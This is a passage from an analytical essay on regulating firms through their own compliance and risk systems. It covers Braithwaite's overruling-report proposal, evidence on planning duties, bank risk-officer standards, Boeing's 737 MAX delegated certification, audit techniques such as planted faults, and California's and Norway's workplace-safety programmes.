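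The logic is sound, but the agency would have to learn each firm's costs largely from the firm, which has an incentive to exaggerate them. Publishing the approved rules would help, since rivals, unions and neighbours could then see which firms had obtained lenient rules. Braithwaite assumed a public register of company rules. Massachusetts instead keeps toxic-chemical plans confidential, which protects trade secrets but prevents such comparisons.

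### Whether planning duties reduce harm

Some of the best evidence on planning duties comes from pollution laws. In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted rules that required plants to review how they used toxic chemicals and to develop goals and procedures for reducing the risk. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared changes at plants under these rules with changes at other plants, using data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. Comparing changes avoids crediting the laws when a state's industry was already cleaner. Releases of toxic chemicals, measured in pounds, fell further at the plants that had to plan, and those plants were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source.

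The main weakness is that plants report their own releases to the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database, and regulators have little means of checking the figures. The data could understate the law's benefit, because a plant that studies its processes for the first time may discover releases it had never counted. But the data could also overstate it, since a plant that has promised the state a reduction has a reason to report one. A plant can also cut its use of a chemical to just below the reporting threshold, which removes all its releases of that chemical from the record.

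Reporting can distort such results. In *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, Bui (2011) examined state pollution-prevention programmes and found that reported releases tended to rise where states charged filing fees. She suspected that plants had changed what they reported, not necessarily what they released. Penalties for failing to report had little effect overall, but lowered reported releases of chemicals that regulators could easily monitor.

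*The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (Bui and Kapon, 2011), a later version of the study, followed 6,486 manufacturing plants from 1988 to 2003 and found that the state programmes reduced average annual releases by 11% to 15%. It measured technical advice, seminars, grants, awards, filing fees and reporting penalties rather than the planning laws Bennear studied, so it can't confirm that a duty to plan works. But if the states that required planning also gave plants more help, that help may explain some of the improvement Bennear found.

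Bui and Kapon also found evidence that Bennear's comparison may understate the effect. In states that adopted programmes before 1990, releases fell by 23% to 28%, while later adopters showed no clear effect. Plants in the later states seem to have already learned from others in their industry. If plants outside Bennear's 14 states copied methods that planning had uncovered, they would have improved too, narrowing the gap between the two groups.

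The improvement may not last. Bui found that the effects of some programmes faded. Where states offered educational outreach, for example, releases fell sharply at first, but the effect did not last. She suggested that plants might have cut pollution to avoid stricter regulation, then relaxed their efforts when it did not come. The effect of a planning duty could also fade once a firm has made the cheap changes. Requiring a new plan every few years would make the firm look again, but it would not make the remaining changes cheaper.

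The effects of food safety rules can be measured without relying on firms' own reports. Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP*, studied a rule that required juice processors to do the same kind of hazard planning as meat plants, known as HACCP. They used public-health records of foodborne illness from 1998 to 2008 to compare the change in juice-related illness with the change in a group the rule did not affect. They estimated that the rule prevented 462 to 508 illnesses a year and that its benefits compared favourably with its costs.

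According to Food Safety Magazine's *Juice HACCP Approaches a Milestone*, the FDA finalised the rule in January 2001 and phased it in over three years, so the data include about five years of full operation. That is fairly short for illnesses that occur in outbreaks, because one large outbreak can change the yearly figures considerably.

The juice rule also required more than planning. Food Safety Magazine's *Recent FDA Juice HACCP Regulations* reports that the FDA accepted advice to combine planning with a "5-log reduction" standard, which requires firms to cut the number of harmful microbes by a factor of 100,000. That standard may have prevented many of the illnesses by itself, so the study is better evidence for combining a plan with a measurable target than for planning alone.

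Critics doubt that the food rules worked at all. *Federal Regulation of Food Safety*, from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, calls the three earlier HACCP mandates failures and cites a study concluding that the costs of one rule could "plausibly exceed" its benefits. Minor and Parrett's estimate is hard to reconcile with that verdict on juice, but it provides little evidence about meat or seafood, where the hazards and inspection arrangements were different.

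## Protecting the internal risk function from management

Even a good plan depends on staff who check whether managers follow it, and those managers often control the checkers' pay and promotion. Braithwaite expected managers to ignore most compliance advice that was expensive to follow. His main remedy was to require the director of the compliance group to tell the regulator whenever management overruled the group. A director who failed to do so would commit a crime.

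### How the overruling report works

The director would gain no power to stop production. Management could still continue a violation or refuse to discipline the people responsible, but the regulator would hear about it from an insider who understood the problem. Prosecutors could use the compliance group's report as evidence and to decide which employees to subpoena. The regulator could also concentrate its inspectors on companies that often overruled their compliance staff.

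Braithwaite used the example of Kepone, an insecticide that earned Allied Chemical about $600,000 a year in profit. The company's unlawful discharges of Kepone into the James River in Virginia eventually cost it almost $30 million in fines, legal fees, settlements and voluntary efforts to make amends. That is 50 years' profit, but a manager who expects to escape detection does not compare the two sums directly. If discovery costs $30 million, another year of discharges pays as long as the chance of discovery that year is below 2%, because

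0.02 × $30 million = $600,000.

A manager who rarely sees an inspector could easily believe the chance is lower than that. If the compliance director must report the decision, discovery becomes almost certain, and any penalty above $600,000 a year makes the discharges unprofitable. This lower threshold matters because a violation reported in its first year would probably cost a company far less than $30 million.

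The report would also make it harder for middle managers to hide a problem from their superiors. Allied's chief executive did not know what Kepone was until the scandal broke. A prosecution would draw his attention to the managers who had overruled the compliance group, and they might well lose their jobs. Braithwaite had little doubt that Allied would have fixed the problem under his scheme. He was probably too confident, since the compliance group would first have had to find the discharges and recognise them as illegal.

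The director also needs a reason to report. Under the proposal, a regulator that discovered an offence by other means would subpoena the compliance group's files to see whether the director had known. Directors could also have to sign a quarterly declaration that the company had corrected, or they had reported, every violation they had found. Braithwaite thought a few prosecutions would persuade most directors to expose the company rather than risk conviction. He admitted that this might give directors too much power, so that management would give way on matters the rules were never meant to cover.

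A more likely problem is that management will stop the compliance group from reaching a clear finding. A compliance director who knows that a finding would be unwelcome can ask for more data or describe a violation as a matter for discussion, and then management has nothing to overrule. The device is also much weaker in disputes about the size of a risk, because continuing to run a risk may not be illegal. A law could cover such disputes by requiring a report whenever management goes ahead against the risk staff's advice.

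### Reporting lines, pay and dismissal

Reporting when management overrules compliance staff works only if those staff are independent enough to object. Braithwaite's interviews with drug companies showed that a marketing manager might press the quality control manager to pass a batch that was almost good enough when the product was scarce and large customers threatened to switch to a competitor. A plant manager with a production target might do the same.

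Some American drug companies dealt with this by having the quality control director sign a written decision on every batch. Only the company president could overrule it, and only in writing. Braithwaite thought presidents would rarely do so, because losing one batch matters much less to a president than to a marketing manager, and the president would be personally exposed if the batch injured someone.

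He recommended similar arrangements throughout a large company. The head of compliance should report to the chief executive or to an audit committee of the board. In each subsidiary, the compliance manager should answer mainly to the compliance group at headquarters, which would decide on hiring, dismissal and bonuses. Headquarters should also control the compliance unit's budget. He suggested that a company might have to notify the regulator when it dismissed a compliance director and explain why. This safeguard takes little effort, and it matters most when a company dismisses a director before there is anything to report.

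For workplace safety, he suggested adding workers or union representatives to the compliance group, since they would be less willing to trade their own safety for profit. Short terms in the group would give management less time to win them over. At the San Onofre nuclear plant in California, the contractor Bechtel replaced some government inspections with joint monthly inspections by workers and managers. If management rejected any of the team's recommendations, it had to explain why.

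None of this guarantees independence. Braithwaite conceded that executives without control of pay and budgets could still refuse travel requests, hand out bad offices and reshuffle staff. But he had seen many compliance groups at reputable drug companies win arguments against executives who wanted to put profit first, and he thought chief executives had to avoid antagonising important groups of staff. His argument about the cautious president applies only when the decision is small for the company as a whole. If the company's future depends on one product, the president may be under more pressure than the marketing manager.

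### What inspectors should be allowed to read

A regulator can't easily judge a compliance group without reading its reports, but staff who expect an inspector to read them may stop writing frankly. The FDA faced this problem in 1978, when it introduced rules for laboratories that test drugs on animals. Critics had alleged that companies were replacing animals that fell ill during experiments. The rules, as published by FindLaw, require every laboratory to have a quality assurance unit that is "entirely separate from and independent of" the staff running the study. The unit reports to management, so that managers can't claim ignorance of a violation.

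Companies objected that the FDA would read these reports and that consumer groups could then obtain them under the Freedom of Information Act. They argued that the units would begin writing for the public and stop telling management what was wrong. The agency accepted the argument and later restated its policy for every kind of company it regulates. In a guide for its inspectors, the FDA (2007) said that inspectors would not read or copy quality assurance audits during routine inspections, but could ask for written certification that the company had carried out the audits and taken any corrective action required. The agency could still obtain the reports in litigation, with a warrant, or when investigating the sponsor of a clinical trial for cause. It also kept its access to required records on product failures and manufacturing errors.

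Braithwaite would also have kept routine reports confidential, but only while management followed the compliance group's advice. If management decided not to correct a violation, the director would have to tell the regulator. Under the FDA's policy, management can reject a frank report and the inspector may never find out, unless the company admits it or the agency investigates for another reason. Braithwaite's version seems better on this point, because confidentiality doesn't benefit the public once management has decided to do nothing.

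American coal mines used another arrangement, in which a designated examiner checked for hazards before each shift and recorded them in a book that inspectors could read. According to Braithwaite, inspectors cited a recorded violation only if the mine had not corrected it. Examiners regularly recorded serious violations even though they knew inspectors would see them. He could find no prosecution of an examiner for leaving one out, so fear of punishment probably does not explain their candour. But examiners were miners themselves, so they had a stronger reason to record a loose roof than a laboratory employee has to record a colleague's poor paperwork.

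| Arrangement | What inspectors can routinely read | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| FDA policy of 2007 | Certification that the company has done its audits and corrected problems | Management ignores a frank report and nobody outside finds out |
| Braithwaite's proposal | Reports of decisions to overrule the compliance group | Staff avoid findings that management would have to overrule |
| Coal-mine examinations | The whole record, with citations only for uncorrected violations | The examiner leaves a hazard out |
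| FDA rules for medical devices since February 2026 | Internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews | Staff write the reports for the inspector |

The FDA has since changed its policy on medical devices. Since 2 February 2026, according to the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation*, its inspectors may read device makers' internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews. During rulemaking, several commenters warned that audit reports would become less complete and less useful. The FDA (2024) replied that it wanted to align its rules with those of other countries, whose regulators could already read the reports. It added that its own inspectors already had access to much of the underlying data and to the corrective actions that followed audits.

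This reply is more convincing about the burden on companies than about candour. Firms that sold only in the United States had never had to show their audits to a foreign regulator, and the FDA offered no evidence that firms selling abroad wrote audits as frank as theirs. Researchers could test whether the change made audits less frank by comparing how many serious problems device makers' audits recorded before and after February 2026. Drug companies could serve as a comparison group, because the FDA did not change its manufacturing rules for drugs. Researchers would need the companies' cooperation to see the older reports.

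Publicity seems to be part of the problem, judging by banking. Bank examiners in the United States routinely read internal audit reports, but the material they obtain is largely exempt by law from freedom-of-information requests. A regulator that wants to read internal reports can therefore at least promise staff that competitors, journalists and claimants' lawyers will not read them too, although this does not help employees who fear the regulator itself.

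### Standards for bank risk officers

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, adopted many of these safeguards in its 2014 "heightened standards" for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Under these standards, the head of risk is one level below the chief executive and has unrestricted access to the board. No executive who runs a business line may oversee the independent risk staff. The board or its risk committee approves the appointment, removal and pay of the head of risk.

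The standards also include a form of overruling report, in which risk staff should tell the board about significant cases where they assess a risk differently from the chief executive, or where the chief executive does not follow the bank's own risk rules. Braithwaite had mentioned reporting to the board as a weaker alternative to his own scheme. It is weaker because the board may side with the chief executive, but examiners can read board papers, so a recorded disagreement may still reach the regulator.

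Formal standards did not quickly change practice at Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks they covered. Between 2011 and 2016 the bank dismissed about 5,300 employees over sales abuses that included opening accounts without customers' permission. An investigation for its independent directors reported in 2017 that central control staff had deferred too much to the business units, and that the retail bank's risk officer had answered to the head of that business. That reporting line was almost the reverse of the one Braithwaite had recommended for subsidiaries.

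American regulators have recently been moving away from such standards. In December 2025 the OCC (2025) proposed raising the asset threshold for applying them from $50 billion to $700 billion, to reduce the burden on banks and focus on the largest and most complex ones. The number of banks covered would fall from 38 to eight, according to *OCC Wants 'Heightened Standards' Only For Biggest Banks* (Jarvis, 2025). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out in *OCC Proposes to Raise Threshold for Applying Guidelines Establishing Heightened Standards* that most large banks could then choose the risk framework that suited them best. The OCC's (2026) list of final rules from April to 1 September 2026 does not include the change.

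In August 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation finalised a rule that makes it harder for examiners to criticise a bank formally. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that the new standards direct examiners towards material financial risks and away from process and documentation. *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the rule leaves more of the responsibility for managing risk with banks.

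There is a reasonable case for the rule, because examiners who criticise missing documents encourage banks to comply only on paper. But a board's refusal to listen to its head of risk may look like a procedural problem until the bank loses money. If examiners hesitate to raise such problems early, the rule will give banks' risk staff more work and less outside support. Its effect depends largely on whether examiners treat a weak risk function as a material financial risk in itself.

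Britain relies more on personal accountability. Under rules in force since March 2016, a bank's chief risk officer needs the regulators' approval before taking the job, and a signed statement sets out the officer's responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, the regulators can penalise the officer for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. Senior managers must also disclose anything the regulators would reasonably expect to be told. This is close to Braithwaite's duty to report, although a breach normally leads to a fine or a ban, not a criminal conviction.

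Under the British rules, a bank also can't remove its head of risk without the board's approval, and it must tell the regulators when a senior manager leaves. Other executives are personally accountable, so a regulator can punish one who interferes with internal controls. In 2018 the regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter that the bank was treating as whistleblowing, though Staley kept his job.

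Personal liability may make chief risk officers more willing to challenge colleagues, because they could be held liable for staying silent. It may also lead them to write long memos that protect themselves but do little to reduce the risk.

### Whether banks with stronger risk functions took less risk

The best-known test of these ideas is Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli's 2013 paper *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*. They studied just over 70 of the largest listed bank holding companies in the United States and built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk function was. The index included whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also included the experience of the board's risk committee and how often that committee met.

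Ellul and Yerramilli then compared the index with tail risk, the danger of rare but very large losses. They measured this partly by how far a bank's shares fell, on average, on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks with a higher index before the financial crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns during it. From 1995 to 2010, a higher index in one year was associated with lower tail risk and higher return on assets in the next.

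A cautious board may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, in which case the officer would reflect the bank's caution rather than cause it. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this problem by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any permanent difference in caution between banks. But if a new chief executive strengthens the risk function and sells the riskiest business in the same year, the method can't separate the effects of the two changes. The bias could also run the other way, since a bank that plans to take more risk may hire more people to control it, which would make the risk function look less useful than it is.

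The result is also hard to use as a justification for regulation, because a chief risk officer's high pay relative to the chief executive's may show that the bank already valued the officer's judgement. A regulator can require a bank to appoint a chief risk officer and give the officer access to the board, but a post created to satisfy an examiner might not have the same effect.

Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid tested the reporting line more directly in a 2012 study of American banks. Banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had better share returns and return on equity during the crisis than banks where the officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. This supports Braithwaite's advice about reporting lines, but boards also choose those lines, so the same doubt about causation applies. Together the two studies make it more likely than not that a strong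 risk function helps, but they do not show how much of the benefit a regulator could obtain by requiring one.

### Boeing's delegated certification

Boeing shows the risk of giving a company's employees official authority without separating them from the company's commercial interests. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long relied on manufacturers' engineers to check whether aircraft meet its rules. It used to appoint these engineers individually and deal with them directly. Under a newer system, which Boeing joined in 2009, the company selected and managed them. Boeing had about 1,500 such employees when it developed the 737 MAX, and the FAA office overseeing them had fewer than 50 staff.

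Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. A committee of the House of Representatives reported in September 2020 that in a 2012 simulator test a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS, and had judged the result catastrophic. FAA guidance assumed a response within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency.

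The committee also obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the authorised employees who responded, 39% said they perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey shows that many of the people performing the FAA's checks did not feel free to act independently. It does not prove that pressure caused the crashes, since engineers may also have misjudged how pilots would react.

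A duty to report overrulings might not have been enough here. Apparently, none of the employees who knew about the simulator test had objected and been overruled, so there may have been no decision to report. The duty would have had to cover important safety information as well as disagreements. Pressure also came from senior management, who had a strong reason to play down what was new about the plane because Boeing had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots to train for the MAX in a simulator. Braithwaite's cautious president had much less at stake, since he was risking only one batch of tablets.

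An internal warning also achieves little if the regulator ignores it. The House committee described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical specialists and accepted Boeing's position. A compliance director who reported to such an agency would take a serious personal risk for little result.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act made it unlawful for a supervisor at a manufacturer of large airliners to interfere with an employee doing delegated work, including by threats, harassment or assigning conflicting duties. It also gave the FAA a role in deciding who could do this work and required the agency to provide advisers whom those employees could speak to directly. Congress penalized the manager who applied the pressure, whereas Braithwaite would have penalized the compliance director who stayed silent.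 The two penalties would work better together, because interference is hard to prove unless the victim reports it.

The Act also set up an expert panel, which reported in February 2024 after more than 250 interviews. The panel found that Boeing's reorganisation of its delegated unit had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that decided who would be furloughed first. Braithwaite had wanted to take control of pay and dismissal away from line managers first, and Boeing had not fully done this five years after the second crash.

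The pressure also continued. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the delegated unit to approve a 737 MAX that the member had already decided did not comply, so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. In this case the FAA at least learned about the pressure.

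The FAA has narrowed the delegation without ending it. It took over issuing final airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it allowed Boeing to issue them again in alternate weeks. It also renewed Boeing's wider authority for three years from June 2025, which lets the company's employees keep certifying its aircraft on the government's behalf.

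## Inspecting how the system works in practice

Boeing's survey of its authorised employees revealed pressure that an inspector could not have found by reading the company's procedures manual. An auditor has to look at how people use a risk system to learn whether it works. The table lists six steps for doing this, using the example of a workshop where a metal press has crushed a worker's hand.

| Step | What the auditor does in the workshop | How a firm could pass without a working system |
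|---|---|---|
| Read the plan | Notes who should check the guards on the presses, how often, and who must stop a press if its guard is missing | Copy a good plan from another firm |
| Sample decisions | Picks 20 old repair requests and follows each from the first report to the repair | Leave awkward requests out of the records |
| Interview staff | Asks press operators, without their manager, what they did the last time a guard jammed | Coach the staff, or decide who is available |
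| Trace an incident | Asks which part of the plan should have prevented the injury, and why it did not | Blame the injured worker |
| Spot-check the site | Walks round the presses and compares the guards with the latest inspection record | Keep the auditor at reception while staff refit the guards |
| Plant a known fault | Fits a guard wrongly on an idle press and waits to see whether the next check catches it | Find out about the test in advance |

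The auditor reads the plan first to learn what should have happened before judging what did. Planting a fault comes last because staff will be on their guard once they hear about it. On an unannounced visit, it makes sense to walk round the site first, before anyone can tidy it. Few auditors will have time to take all six steps for every hazard, so it is probably better to follow two or three hazards through all six than to read the whole plan and stop there.

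### Records, interviews and incidents

The auditor should choose which decisions to examine, because the firm would pick its best work. A random sample shows how the firm handles routine cases. The auditor can then add cases that probably caused an argument, such as a batch that only just passed or a repair that a manager postponed.

Records that staff keep for other purposes are especially useful, because they are hard to fake consistently. Braithwaite describes a medical director at a drug company who suspected that a scientist had run only ten safety trials of a drug and invented the results of another 90. The director could quietly check how many animals the scientist had taken from the store, how much of the drug he had used and how many samples he had tested. If an outside inspector had asked the same questions, the scientist might have poured some of the drug down the sink so that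 the amount used matched the trials he had claimed.

Braithwaite wanted government auditors to check how many violators a company had disciplined. A low number is hard to interpret, because the company may have few violations or a lenient compliance group. An auditor can tell which only by finding some violations independently and checking what the company did about them.

In interviews, auditors learn more by asking about a particular occasion than by asking about the rules. Most operators can recite the rule about guards, but an operator who describes the last time a guard jammed will usually reveal whether anyone stopped the press. The auditor can then ask the supervisor about the same occasion and compare the answers.

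Tracing an incident helps the auditor locate the fault in the system. If nobody had identified the hazard, the firm's analysis was poor. If the firm had identified it but done nothing, the problem lies with whoever controls the money or the production schedule. If the firm had a safeguard that people ignored, the auditor should look at training, supervision and the pace of work. If everyone followed the plan and the injury still happened, the plan needs to change. In industries where accidents are rare, auditors can trace near misses in the same way.

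Several of these steps work better when the firm doesn't expect them. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2025) estimates that unpredictable timing of American nursing home inspections produced as much extra effort from the homes as inspecting 10% more often. An agency can get that benefit without hiring more inspectors.

### Planting known faults

The quality manager who slipped understrength samples into his laboratory's work could not have checked that work just by reading the records. If his staff recorded every weak result as 100%, their records would look exactly like those of a careful laboratory that had received only good samples. He could tell the two apart only by submitting samples he knew were weak.

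A few planted faults don't prove much, though. If a laboratory misses a share *q* of weak samples, the chance that it catches all of *n* planted ones is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

A laboratory that misses 30% of weak samples would still catch all three in a three-sample test about 34% of the time. To be 95% confident that a laboratory misses fewer than 10%, an auditor would have to plant 29 weak samples and see the laboratory catch every one, because 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047. The auditor learns more from a failure than from a pass, since one missed sample is enough reason to start asking why.

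Auditors can also use planted faults to help estimate how many real faults a firm has missed. Suppose a laboratory catches 16 of 20 planted weak samples, or 80%, and reports 40 real weak samples over the same period. There were probably about 50 real weak samples, so the laboratory missed about ten. This assumes planted faults are as hard to notice as real ones. If they are easier to notice, the auditor will underestimate the number missed.

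Government inspectors could not legally copy the quality manager's test, so a regulator wanting to use this method would probably need a new power. The law granting that power would also have to deal with safety, because someone must remove any planted fault the firm misses. One solution is for the regulator to prepare the test and a senior internal auditor to carry it out, without telling the staff being tested.

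Governments test their own security staff this way. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock weapons or explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. An auditor who had read only the screeners' procedures and training records would have had no reason to expect such a high failure rate.

### California's injury prevention programmes

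California has required every employer to run an injury and illness prevention programme since 1991. The employer must tell workers about risks, survey the workplace regularly, correct the hazards it finds, train workers and investigate injuries. State law, as published by Justia, also requires inspectors to evaluate this programme during every inspection and to interview a sample of employees. Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, gave inspectors similar instructions in *Enforcement of 8 CCR Section 3203* (1992). As revised in 2003, the instructions required at least interviews and made reading records and inspecting the workplace optional parts of the evaluation.

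In practice, many inspectors did roughly the opposite. RAND, a non-profit research organisation, published the first evaluation of the rule, *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program*, in 2012. John Mendeloff, who led the study, thought the rule had achieved little mainly because inspectors often reviewed only the employer's written document. Agency leaders had told the researchers much the same, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *RAND Finds I2P2 Works in California, When It's Enforced* (2012).

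The pattern of citations fits this account. *Workplace safety program can reduce injuries if aggressively enforced, study finds* (2012), a RAND announcement carried by Medical Xpress, reports that inspectors found a violation of the rule in about 25% of inspections. In about 20% of inspections, they cited only a breach of the duty to have a written programme, for which the average penalty was $150. In the other 5%, they cited a specific failure, such as not training workers, not finding and correcting hazards, or not investigating injuries.

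RAND used two tests to check whether this difference mattered. The "lookback" test compared workplaces' injury records from before their inspections. If the required practices prevent injuries, employers who neglect them should have had worse records. Employers that inspectors cited for specific failures did tend to have worse records, but those without a written programme did not, so a missing document was a poor sign of danger.

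The "change" test asked what happened after the citation. In simplified form, it measured

effect = change in the injury rate at cited workplaces − change at other inspected workplaces.

After subtracting any general trend in injuries and adjusting for other factors that affect injury rates, RAND found that injuries fell by more than 20% over the next two years at workplaces where inspectors had cited specific failures. It found no such improvement where inspectors had cited an employer only for lacking a written programme. For a workplace with 100 employees, the fall amounted to about one injury a year. Most estimates put the value of preventing an injury at $15,000 to $50,000, at least 100 times the average penalty for a missing document.

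### How far to trust the 20%

Inspectors did not choose at random which employers to cite. They were more likely to find specific failures when investigating an accident or inspecting a larger workplace. They mostly cited small, non-union workplaces for having no written programme, often on a first inspection.

This matters because injury rates go up and down by chance. A workplace that averages five injuries a year might have eight in a bad year and be inspected as a result. If it then returns to five, injuries will have fallen by almost 40% even if the inspection had no effect. RAND reduced this problem by comparing cited workplaces with others that inspectors had visited, and by analysing accident investigations separately from other inspections. It could not remove the problem completely, because inspectors may still have cited employers whose injuries were temporarily high.

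Differences between inspectors may also explain part of the result. An inspector who takes the time to ask about training will probably notice more unguarded machines too, and fixing those machines may have prevented some of the injuries. Employers might also have reported fewer injuries after a citation without becoming safer. The real effect of the citations is therefore more likely to be below 20% than above it. But even a 10% fall in injuries would be worth far more than the agency spent on asking a few more questions.

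Len Welsh, who ran the agency from 2003 to 2011, rejected the criticism of his inspectors, telling Insurance Journal (2012) that "you can't draw from a study like that the inspector wasn't inspecting enough". He had a point about the statistics, since inspectors might have cited few specific failures because few existed. The statements by the agency's leaders are better evidence that inspectors stopped too soon.

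RAND found no evidence that the state's rate of workplace deaths fell after the rule took effect, but deeper inspections were too rare to have had a visible effect statewide. Even if inspectors had visited every workplace and found specific failures in the same 5% of cases, a 20% fall in injuries at those workplaces would have reduced the state's total by only about 1%, assuming they had average injury rates. Normal year-to-year variation would easily hide a similar change in deaths.

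The statewide result is more informative about employers that no inspector had visited. If the duty alone had led most of them to run effective programmes, deaths should have fallen noticeably. Inspectors also found violations in the same share of first inspections in 2007 as in 1993, so after 14 years of the rule, new employers were apparently no more likely to comply before an inspector arrived. Occupational Health & Safety reports that the chance of an inspection had fallen by almost half since 1991. Cited employers usually complied by their next inspection, but Mendeloff told Insurance Journal that enforcement often seemed to allow "a superficial compliance".

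RAND thought higher penalties and more publicity could help, but expected more from two changes in how inspectors worked. Inspectors could assess employers' programmes in greater depth, and they could ask why the programme had not prevented each hazard or injury they found. The second change seems particularly practical because it does not require a separate audit; inspectors can start from a hazard they have already found, such as an unguarded press.

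### The same weakness in 2025

The California State Auditor's *The Division of Occupational Safety and Health* (2025) covered 60 case files from July 2019 to June 2024, including 15 inspections that followed complaints. In seven of those 15, the inspector recorded no violation of the prevention rule and the file contained no complete evaluation of the employer's programme.

Two investigations of deaths show the difference between collecting a firm's written programme and assessing it. In the first, the inspector checked the programme against a list, interviewed workers and managers about it, and explained in the file why it had not worked. The agency cited the employer, which changed its programme. In the second, the file contained a copy of the programme but no sign that the inspector had assessed it, although the interview notes described unsafe operation of equipment as "common practice".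 The agency did not cite the employer under the prevention rule, but did so a few months later, after another death at a different site.

Interviews were also limited. In three of the 15 complaint inspections, the inspector interviewed only one person, who in two cases was a manager. Five of the inspections probably involved interviews in a language other than English, but none of those files clearly recorded a suitable translator. Workers who don't speak English may know most about the hazards, and an inspector who can't talk to them has to rely on their manager's account.

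Some of the agency's district managers replied that inspectors did evaluate programmes but did not always record it. One added that checklists burdened inspectors and could not capture a good evaluation. The State Auditor reviewed files and could not see what inspectors had thought or asked, so some evaluations may have gone unrecorded. But the agency fines employers for having no written programme, which weakens any argument that its own staff need not keep written records. The agency was also short-staffed, with 32% of its posts vacant in 2023–24.

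The agency issued a new procedure for evaluating programmes in April 2026, during a training course for its enforcement staff that ran from February to May. The California State Auditor has since rated its own recommendation on documenting these evaluations as fully implemented. But the regular audits of case files, which would help show whether inspectors follow the procedure, were still pending at the auditor's one-year follow-up in 2026.

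### What ordinary inspections achieve

Researchers have studied system audits much less than ordinary workplace inspections, in which an inspector looks mainly for hazards such as missing guards or unsafe scaffolding. These inspections matter here because a regulator with limited staff has to choose between the two kinds of work.

In one of the strongest studies, published in 2012, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson used records from 1996 to 2006 to compare 409 Californian firms that the state's safety agency had randomly selected for inspection with 409 similar firms that it had not inspected. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, a review of the study, reports that injuries fell by 9.5% after an inspection and the cost of injury claims by 26%. The researchers found no effect on the firms'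 sales, employment or survival.

The agency selected firms at random, but the study was not quite a randomised experiment because the researchers did not know which other firms had been in the draw. They had to choose matching firms from the same industry and region, some of which the agency might have selected but never visited. Injury trends in the two groups were similar before the inspections, which makes the comparison fairly convincing. The Department of Labor rated the causal evidence as moderate.

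RAND's 20% and this 9.5% measure different things, so they don't show that auditing a firm's system works twice as well as looking for hazards. Levine and his colleagues measured the effect of inspecting a randomly selected firm in a dangerous industry, whether or not the inspector found anything. RAND measured what happened at firms where inspectors had found a serious weakness, and these firms had more room to improve. The inspections in the two studies also overlapped, because every Californian inspection was supposed to include an evaluation of the firm's programme.

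*Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) combined results from Europe and North America. Inspected workplaces had 25% fewer injuries than uninspected ones (relative risk 0.75), with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 43% fewer (0.57 to 0.97). For breaches of safety rules, the relative risk was 0.68, but the interval of 0.45 to 1.01 just includes no effect.

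The average combines studies of very different quality, and in many of them inspectors had chosen which workplaces to visit. An earlier review that Schubert and colleagues describe found a much smaller benefit from enforcing safety laws, with the odds of an accident about 5% lower over three years or more. Ordinary inspections therefore probably prevent injuries, but the size of the effect is uncertain. A regulator that moved all its inspectors from workshop floors to system audits would be replacing ordinary inspections with a method that has weaker evidence behind it. Inspectors can ask RAND's question about why the programme failed without giving up ordinary inspections, because it can be asked during one.

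### Norway's internal control rules

Norway made firms' own systems central to workplace regulation across the economy. Since 1992 its internal control regulations have required employers to set up, document and review a system for meeting health, safety and environmental law, and inspectors audit these systems. Surveys in the late 1990s suggested that only about half of Norwegian firms had introduced internal control, with small firms furthest behind. As in California, many employers did not act on a general duty until somebody checked.

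Those surveys measured whether a system existed, not whether it prevented injuries. In 2007 Lynda Robson and colleagues reviewed international research on voluntary and compulsory workplace safety management systems. The results were mostly favourable, but the reviewers thought the evidence too weak to recommend for or against such systems.

In January 2019 Norway's Office of the Auditor General criticised the supervision of offshore oil companies, even though the industry ought to suit system audits better because its companies are large and have specialist safety staff. The office concluded that the Petroleum Safety Authority's supervision had achieved too little in the cases it examined, and that the authority did not check well enough whether companies had corrected the faults it found. In some cases the authority had relied on the company's written account of how it would correct them.

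The State Auditor found the same weakness among California's inspectors, whose files often lacked evidence that employers had corrected violations. An audit that goes well through all six steps can still end in paper compliance if the auditor accepts a letter as proof of repair. Returning to a sample of firms would help, and the auditor could repeat the interview or planted fault that exposed the problem.

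### Who pays the auditor

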